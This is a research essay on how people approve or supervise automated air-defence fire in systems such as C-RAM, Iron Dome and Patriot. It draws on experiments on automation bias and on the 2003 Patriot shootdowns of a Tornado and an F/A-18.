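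The accounts from 2021 and 2023–24 are weaker evidence, because the radio call and the description of who decides could have been the same if a battle captain had identified an attack and then switched the guns to automatic.

Even for 2009 and 2010, "approval" may not mean approval of each target. An instructor on the Fort Sill course said that the gun will shoot if a target is "in the box" and the crew has approval to fire. That approval could cover one shell, a salvo, or the next few minutes. Army reporters also have more reason to write about people than about switch settings.

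### Iron Dome and MANTIS

Accounts of the Israeli Iron Dome system conflict in the same way. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today that crews must decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, and the outlet reports that soldiers always make the final decision and push the firing switch. Ynetnews likewise describes officers who have only seconds to approve launches by Iron Dome, Patriot and the Arrow anti-ballistic missile. An Iron Dome officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* said that some incidents leave three to five seconds to consider everything and fire, while others leave more. The crew can tell from the rocket's trajectory how much time it has.

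Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) gives the opposite account, in which the automated system would choose entirely by itself because short-range rockets and mortar fire from Gaza would leave less than fifteen seconds to decide. Five soldiers in a trailer near the launchers would monitor the system but would have no time to push a "Fire!" button.

The operators' accounts are probably the better guide to what crews do, since the operators are describing their own work, while Mosaic's article covers the system's development. Mosaic's reason is also weak, because fifteen seconds is several times what the officer in The Jerusalem Post said was enough for some decisions. But Mosaic is describing the shortest-range attacks. If a battery fired automatically at those and waited for approval on longer flights, Mosaic's account could be consistent with those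 in Ynetnews and The Jerusalem Post, though not with Israel Today, which reports that soldiers always make the final decision.

Elisha and the C-RAM crews give different reasons for keeping a person involved. Elisha worried that Iron Dome would waste interceptors on rockets that would miss populated areas and run out before the dangerous ones arrived, so its operator may hold fire to save ammunition. The C-RAM officers talk mainly about clearing the airspace, and a battle captain may hold fire to avoid hitting a helicopter.

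There is much less public evidence about Germany's MANTIS. Its operator monitors the system, but this counts as the supervisory role only if the operator can stop the guns, which Human Rights Watch could not establish. Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the operator monitors instead of approving each shot, since the reported warning time is long enough for a person to approve at least one.

### Decisions that come before the attack

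People limit what the gun can do before the first alarm, whatever mode it is in. Whoever chooses its position decides which parts of the base it can protect and what lies beneath its line of fire. At Fort Sill, the two guns could fire only within narrow sectors, to protect soldiers on neighbouring training areas. In the field, no-engage sectors also protect friendly aircraft. The defended area determines which shells the gun ignores, and the target criteria determine what the computer treats as a shell.

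Engineers far from the base in effect make some of these decisions when they program the software, and commanders may not know about them. Modern War Institute reports that for several months during the 2023–24 attacks, anti-drone missiles kept destroying themselves short of their targets or failing to launch. Engineers had programmed the missiles not to engage drones too close to the base, a sensible safety measure, but commanders had not understood the setting. Once someone explained it, commanders could adjust it case by case according to the risk they were willing to take, and the missiles' success rate improved greatly.

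The authority to fire also comes from above the crew. *FM 3-01*, the U.S. Army's air defence manual, places control of these weapons under the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities. It distinguishes positive control, which uses radar and radio to identify and direct aircraft as they fly, from procedural control, which relies on rules agreed beforehand, such as a corridor that friendly helicopters must use.

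A commander's most general instruction to air defenders is the weapons control status. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece from a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, defines the three levels:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

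Suppose a slow object appears 4 km from the base and doesn't answer the IFF query. Under weapons hold, the crew may fire only if ordered to or if the object attacks. Under weapons tight, the crew needs evidence that the object is hostile, and a missing reply is not enough. Under weapons free, the crew may fire unless something shows that the object is friendly.

Which level is in force matters less for a mortar bomb. A bomb falling towards the base is plainly hostile, and shooting it down is self-defence, so all three levels seem to permit it.

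Weapons control status governs whether unidentified objects may be fired on. It is set separately from the gun's mode, which determines whether the gun fires if the operator does nothing. A crew in manual mode under weapons free must still press the button for each target, but may press it for an unidentified one. A gun in automatic mode could comply with weapons tight if its criteria matched only objects on a ballistic path.

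### Is the standing order the real human decision?

The American Mind argues that soldiers who operate air defences don't seek permission for every trigger pull because the commander has already exercised the controlling judgment by choosing the weapons control status. It says the same could hold for an autonomous weapon. In the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, with few civilian ships nearby, a commander could reasonably choose weapons free or tight. In central Tehran, the article says, the weapon should be on hold, with a human authorising each engagement. It answers the objection that commanders can't be trusted with this choice by arguing that they already set the same statuses for human crews, and that people die when they choose badly. A status also has "a name and an owner", so an investigator knows whom to ask.

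In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from doubts about live supervision. Defensive weapons must act so fast that a person may have no chance to intervene, and operators may accept whatever the machine tells them. Deveraux cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare human-machine teams to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the humans as the body. This reverses the popular image of a centaur, in which a human head directs an animal's body. Deveraux therefore concludes that the most important human decisions are how to set the weapon's parameters, where to position it and whether to activate it.

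Deveraux wants the Pentagon to specify what those decisions require: trained and certified operators, a commander with clear authority, restrictions suited to the mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong. In one imagined case, a swarm of small drones guards a ground unit against enemy drones. Commanders limit where the swarm may fly and engage, and an operator supervises it on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can release the operator from supervising and let the swarm continue alone.

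A standing order also covers cases that the commander who gave it didn't foresee. A commander who orders weapons free at six in the evening, when no flights are due, has not judged whether to fire on a damaged helicopter that diverts to the base at nine with a dead transponder. Sparrow makes this point more generally in a passage Deveraux quotes: "Discrimination is a matter of context, and often of political context."

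Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that this sort of judgment must stay with people. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the gunners to fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a machine might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but should not have made the decision.

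This story supports human approval less than Ramos suggests. The person at the scene had several sources of information and the authority to refuse, but approved the wrong shot because every source agreed. A battle captain looking at a convincing but false track would be in much the same position, with far less time. Ramos also limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace".

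A stronger reason to doubt that the old framework transfers unchanged is that weapons free status permits a human crew to fire but doesn't require it to, so a soldier who notices something odd can still wait. A gun in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its criteria. The American Mind applies the same status to both, which leaves out the human crew's own judgment about whether to fire, made in addition to the commander's.

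How much this matters depends on the target. The commander can foresee nearly everything when firing at mortar bombs except an aircraft near the line of fire, and moving the no-engage sectors partly addresses that problem, but much less is foreseeable with drones near an airfield. The American Mind's own test, which depends on how hard it is to tell targets apart, therefore also supports automatic fire at mortar bombs and human approval before firing at drones.

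### The two roles compared

Moving decisions earlier also shifts blame to the people who make them. Deveraux proposes that after a wrongful shot, investigators examine the whole mission, including how the crew identified the target and chose the weapon, as well as the final decision. That seems fair to operators. A battle captain can be held responsible for ignoring a helicopter on the screen, but hardly for a software fault that made it look like a rocket. A supervisor with half a second to act can be held responsible for even less, and more of the responsibility then falls on whoever chose automatic mode and set the criteria. The entries below on training and blame are inferences from the duties that crews describe.

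| | Authorisation role | Supervisory role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information seen | A track that the computer has classed as a threat, a "recommend fire" indication and the air picture; perhaps a camera image of a slow target | The same track and air picture, possibly only moments before the gun fires |
| Action needed | Fire the gun or give the command to fire | Stop the gun, or take it out of automatic mode |
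| Default if the person does nothing | The gun holds fire | The gun fires |
| Time | Until the last moment at which a shot is still useful | Until the gun is ready to fire, unless it has a built-in delay |
| Training | Judging tracks, recognising friendly aircraft and communicating quickly with the gun crew | Knowing the modes, criteria and default settings, spotting errors and staying alert through long quiet shifts |
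| What the person can be blamed for | Approving a shot despite visible signs that it was wrong, or failing to approve a clearly necessary one in time | Failing to stop a wrongful shot when there was time and reason to, or leaving the gun in automatic mode after conditions changed |

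## What experiments show about people who approve and people who supervise

Psychologists and engineers have tested both roles in simulators, usually with students and simulated drones. In the few direct comparisons, people perform slightly better when they must approve an action than when they can only veto it, but these experiments are small. Larger ones measure how often people defer to a machine that is wrong or unreliable. The rate ranges from less than a tenth among American army cadets to well over half among volunteers who were unsure what they had just seen.

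### Approval against veto

Researchers call the authorisation role "management by consent" and the supervisory role "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two roles in 2002 in a simulated search for targets. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four drones, under manual control, consent and exception. The computer's proposals were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and no participant knew beforehand which to expect. Consent had some clear advantages over both manual control and exception.

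The advantage over management by exception may not be robust. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that a second study by Ruff's group found no difference. They also object that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, including flying, navigation and weapons, which makes it hard to tell which part benefited.

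In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell kept the flying and navigation the same and varied only the help with weapons and scheduling. The 12 participants were students, officer trainees and active-duty personnel, recruited for their experience with drones, flying or the military. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. In three versions of the software, the drones fired only when the operator told them to. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself once preset conditions were met, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could veto it.

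The fourth version performed best on several measures, but it also led to more incidents in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Cummings and Mitchell report evidence of automation bias among the operators who used it. Thirty seconds is longer than the mortar bomb's whole flight in the earlier estimate, so lack of time can't be the only reason vetoes fail.

This evidence is thin, though. Twelve people each did two half-hour sessions, for a total of 24, or about six for each version. They had at most two hours of training. The first three versions were also not quite management by consent, because the operator fired the weapon instead of approving a shot the computer had proposed, and firing may keep a person more alert than approving.

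The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much a computer should help the controller choose which missile to send to a new target. They trained 70 engineering students for about an hour and a half and dropped six who did badly in a quiz. The other 64 chose missiles from a printed table, which either gave only the data or also marked the computer's suggestions with icons. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation doesn't necessarily improve performance and that the suggestions could cause automation bias. Their design kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

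Nobody in that experiment approved or vetoed a shot, and a paper table is very different from a weapon console. Cummings and Guerlain's explanation is more useful for C-RAM than the result. They describe the decision as a series of steps, from noticing the target, through comparing the missiles, to giving the order. If a computer proposes one answer, the controller can skip the comparison and reach the final confirmation without knowing enough to spot a mistake. They expect this problem whether the controller must approve the computer's answer or can only veto it.

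### Why attention and understanding fade

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, declines during a long watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after Britain's air force became worried about radar operators missing submarines. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour than during it.

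The computer alerts a C-RAM crew to attacks, so the rare signal the crew has to notice is a wrong alert. A soldier at Al Asad who saw one threat every 125 hours could easily finish a deployment without seeing a wrong alert, and so would have had no practice at recognising one.

A person can also be awake and attentive but no longer understand what is happening, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants made car-navigation decisions with a computer adviser, which then failed. The versions tested included one that acted only if the participant agreed, one that acted unless the participant vetoed, and one that was fully automatic. After the failure, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. They had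 perceived the data about as well as the others, so the problem was that they had stopped working out what the data meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

A driver has time to recover from this, but an air defence crew might not. A supervisor who needs two extra seconds to understand a track uses up nearly half of the 4.5-second window for a short-range rocket.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

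Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most of the recent experiments test only the first error, which is the main danger in the authorisation role.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

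Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, because random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the advice agreed with, participants changed their answer in roughly 46% of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

Bias explains only part of this. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, but a battle captain who knows what a mortar track looks like has less.

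Background knowledge of AI also made a difference. The estimated chance that people would change their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the same is true of crews, a short introduction to the software could leave operators more trusting than no introduction. However, the differences are only a few percentage points, and general knowledge of AI isn't the same as knowledge of a particular weapon.

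Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, deliberately made their participants unsure. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

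The 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the 423 people in a second, online experiment did so 67.3% of the time. The laboratory group's first answers were 72.1% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. A lifelike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. The plain machine, which is much closer to a "recommend fire" indication on a console, still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

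Doubt partly explains these results. People who gave way to the robot in the laboratory had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept to their own judgement. Haste doesn't explain the results, because participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task wasn't particularly stressful and doesn't resemble real military target identification.

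People may defer to a machine's advice no more than to a person's. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48.8% of those with the robot changed their answer, as did 47.6% of those with the human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The cadets were answering a moral question without time pressure, but the result suggests that a captain might defer to a sergeant's recommendation about as readily as to a computer's.

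### Military participants are more sceptical

In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) repeated Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task with 236 officer cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

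| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when the algorithm's advice was right, as a share of rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the matched public sample to make a mistake by following the algorithm. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public sample changed its answers about equally often in both cases.

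Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and conclude that this was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is probably too strong. The percentages are based on 1,592 public rounds and 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant and the algorithm agreed from the start. Someone who keeps a correct answer after the algorithm confirms it hasn't rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues also say that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

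Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to be trained. The cadets knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the test three years later than the public. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, but people who choose West Point may differ in other ways. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

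*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, supports the same conclusion. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detailed information removed this difference, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

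One of those limitations may be that people behave more carefully when researchers are watching. A reader raised this in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, and contrasted the study's findings with reports that operators in Gaza had approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks.

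A bigger difficulty is that people can become less willing to approve a machine's targets without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. A captain who distrusts every recommendation equally would hold fire on some shells as well as some helicopters. The reluctance was also strongest where civilians were likely to die, which is very different from shooting at a mortar bomb. The finding may be more relevant to a slow object near a flight path.

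In simulations of lethal-force decisions, researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may also give an AI aid's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume. That would be a serious failing in a C-RAM crew, which usually has no other way to see a shell.

Experience doesn't reliably protect against automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had failed to flag. Kahn and colleagues didn't test this type of error, which is the one that matters most to a supervisor. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from an aviation case that interface design can contribute to bias even among highly trained pilots.

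### A crew with a few seconds

People are most likely to approve by reflex when the machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Mortar bombs are easy for C-RAM's software to handle. A crew that has approved hundreds of correct recommendations, mostly in drills, has learned that approving is the right response.

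The harm this does depends on which experiment best reflects how a real crew behaves. In the earlier invented example, the captain judged eight of the ten tracks that were not shells in time. If the captain wrongly approved fire at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the gun would fire at fewer than one of those eight on average. At the 58.3% rate in Holbrook's laboratory, it would fire at between four and five. Neither rate transfers directly to a real crew, but the range is wide enough that a crew's habits could matter as much as the gun's default.

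The experiments may also overstate how well the person who approves performs. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study and in Holbrook's committed to an answer before they received any advice. A Phalanx operator, by contrast, sees a track that the computer has already classed as a threat, and someone who has not yet formed a view has less basis for questioning the recommendation.

One remedy for overtrust is "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they get advice, for example by delaying the advice or showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which this reduced overtrust. A five-second pause would use up the whole window for the short-range rocket, but only a small part of the 86 seconds for a slow drone.

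Explanations also take time. The extra detail that reassured the Israeli participants would be of little use to a captain with two seconds for each shell. Kahn and colleagues add that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. A display that shows uncertainty at a glance would suit a fast decision better. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the screen didn't show uncertainty visually. A C-RAM display might use a different colour for a track that only partly fits a ballistic path.

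A supervisor has even less time. Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that people who have been watching a machine understand the situation less well to begin with, and the half-second that Singer describes leaves no time to catch up. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, accept that live supervision may not be feasible for point defence (weapons that protect one small area). A veto could still work if the supervisor acts before the attack, for example by taking the gun out of automatic mode when a helicopter is due. But the supervisor would have to notice the helicopter during a long, quiet shift, and Mackworth's finding applies to such shifts.

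Workload affects both roles. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators with little to do worked in much the same way at every level of automation, but those who reached the limit of what they could handle adopted two very different strategies, with varying success. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. A crew's record with single rockets may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle a salvo.

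Drills that include wrong recommendations could counter some of this. An operator who has caught a false track in training knows that the computer can make mistakes and has practised rejecting its recommendations. This follows from Lyell and Coiera's comparison. However, a drill that made operators too suspicious would lead to fewer interceptions.

These participants were all very different from a trained C-RAM crew. Cummings and Mitchell's operators trained for two hours at most, while the sailors at Fort Sill had a ten-week course. The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade, whereas a C-RAM crew may be where the shell will land. Crews also work in teams, and at Fort Sill a second person checked the target at the gun. Practice and teamwork probably reduce mistakes on familiar tracks. Fear and fatigue probably increase them, and years of working with a machine that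 has always been right may do so too.

None of these experiments had certified crews approve some engagements and supervise others under time pressure, with an occasional friendly aircraft among the shells. Such an experiment would take many sessions, because if one track in 100 were friendly, a crew would have to judge 1,000 tracks to see ten friendly aircraft. A higher share of friendly aircraft would make the test quicker but would also teach the crew to expect mistakes.

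## Accidents under supervised automatic fire: Patriot and Phalanx

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating Patriot, the Army's surface-to-air missile system, faced a mix of hostile and friendly tracks. They fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Three aircrew died. Patriot can fire either with an operator's approval or automatically under an operator's supervision, and the two shootdowns partly show how each role can fail. Neither happened simply because a supervisor was too slow to stop the system from firing.

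### Patriot's two modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its semi-automatic and automatic modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator has the authorisation role, and the system will not fire without approval. In automatic mode, the operator has the supervisory role, and the system fires unless the operator halts the engagement. In either mode, the operator can also abort the missile in flight, whereas a Phalanx crew cannot stop its bullets once they are fired.

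One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the control logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have been used at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

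When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to take part in each step. The Army was very pleased with the results after the war. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot hit one.

The argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles is similar to the one for mortar bombs, since both targets are fast and follow a recognisable path. But it holds only if the computer can tell what is a missile, and in 2003 Patriot's computer twice classed a friendly aircraft, or something near one, as a missile.

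### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

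The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

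IFF should have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used both encrypted IFF (Mode 4) and unencrypted IFF (Mode 1). The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't answer it, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

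The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's attention to human factors, gives less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may be counting from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the computer classified it as a missile. A minute is ten times what Andrews and colleagues estimated for an average approval, so haste alone doesn't explain the shot if the board is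 right, though it might if the crew had less than ten seconds.

The board also found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the right choice, but the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that believed the symbol also had a strong reason not to wait, because the missile appeared to be heading for them.

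The battery's operating mode is less clear. The board's summary doesn't name it, but describes a crew that decided whether to engage and then launched a missile. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators also concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. This wording suggests that a person approved the shot. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley's account implies that units were in automatic mode at the time.

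Both could be true if the mode depended on the type of target. Hawley writes that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew could let the computer engage those and still approve shots at anything else. So a human probably approved the shot at the Tornado, but the published findings are inconclusive.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

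Ten days later Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook his plane for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated the plane's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

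Their confidence was probably misplaced. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. The article applies this explanation to the F/A-18 but not to the Tornado. If ghost tracks were the cause here, the other battery's report came from the same fault and was not independent confirmation.

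According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

The official summary, as the Washington Post reports it, states more directly that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version seems more likely to be complete, because it explains how a readiness order could have led to a launch, and Hawley had studied the inquiry documents and discussed them with the officer who led the Army's investigation. The summary also stated that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before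 shootdown*.

The accounts also differ on what the operators saw. The summary says they mistook a plane for a missile, but Hawley believes they saw a ghost track, with no real object behind it. In his account, the Patriot interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker, and found the F/A-18 nearby. If he is right, IFF could not have helped, because a ghost track has no transponder, and studying the screen more closely would have helped only someone who knew that ghost tracks existed.

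The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it found there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command, which ran the war, eventually decided against any discipline.

### What the two shootdowns say about the roles

If a person did approve the shot at the Tornado, approval failed to prevent the error because the crew had no information that contradicted the computer's classification. The display showed a missile symbol, IFF received no reply, and the crew could reach the people who might have recognised the mistake only through a radio relay. Someone supervising automatic fire would have had the same information and would probably have allowed the launch.

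The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to classify. Patriot was in automatic mode, which puts the operator in the supervisory role, but its launchers were on standby, so it would not fire unless someone acted. The order to make the launchers ready therefore amounted to approval to fire, which the director who gave it didn't realise. The commanders who introduced the standby rule had in effect required human authorisation without making clear which act gave it.

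In semi-automatic mode, making the launchers ready would not have fired anything. The plane might still have been shot down, because the operator would then have had to decline to fire at a track that two batteries and the command centre all believed was a missile.

The earlier cost model gives another way to compare the roles. Two of the eleven tracks that Patriot fired at, or 18%, were not hostile. At that share, requiring approval is better if a wrongful shot is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed interception. That isn't clearly true for ballistic missiles. One wrongful shootdown killed two people and the other killed one, whereas a Scud that Patriot failed to stop in 1991 killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. The threshold may be lower than 4.5, because the 18% leaves out any friendly tracks at which crews declined to fire. However, the model assumes that people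 never approve a wrong shot, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably did.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that vigilance was only the last part of the problem.

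In Hawley's account, the problem began with design. Engineers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, but nobody worked out what those tasks were or tested whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully fix this in the software, and the Army didn't cover it in training, so crews didn't know to watch for it.

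Training made things worse because crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a procedure until they could perform it correctly. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. The Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the success of 1991, and it tended to put inexperienced people in the posts that controlled firing.

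Hawley calls software "brittle" when it copes with expected situations but fails in ambiguous ones, and argues that drills make crews brittle in the same way. This undermines the main reason for having an operator, which is to catch the computer's mistakes. If both have learned only the standard cases, they will tend to fail together. The result was automation bias, and Hawley concludes in *Patriot Wars* that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

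The Defense Science Board similarly found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. But the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

*Machine Failing* disputes the emphasis on crews. It argues that even experienced operators would have had very little time and information with which to overrule the computer, and that the deeper cause was therefore how the Army bought the system. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, did not have users evaluate Patriot until development was almost finished, too late to change the basic design. Pilots and operators already knew about many of the identification problems, and pilots feared flying where Patriot radars kept locking on to them.

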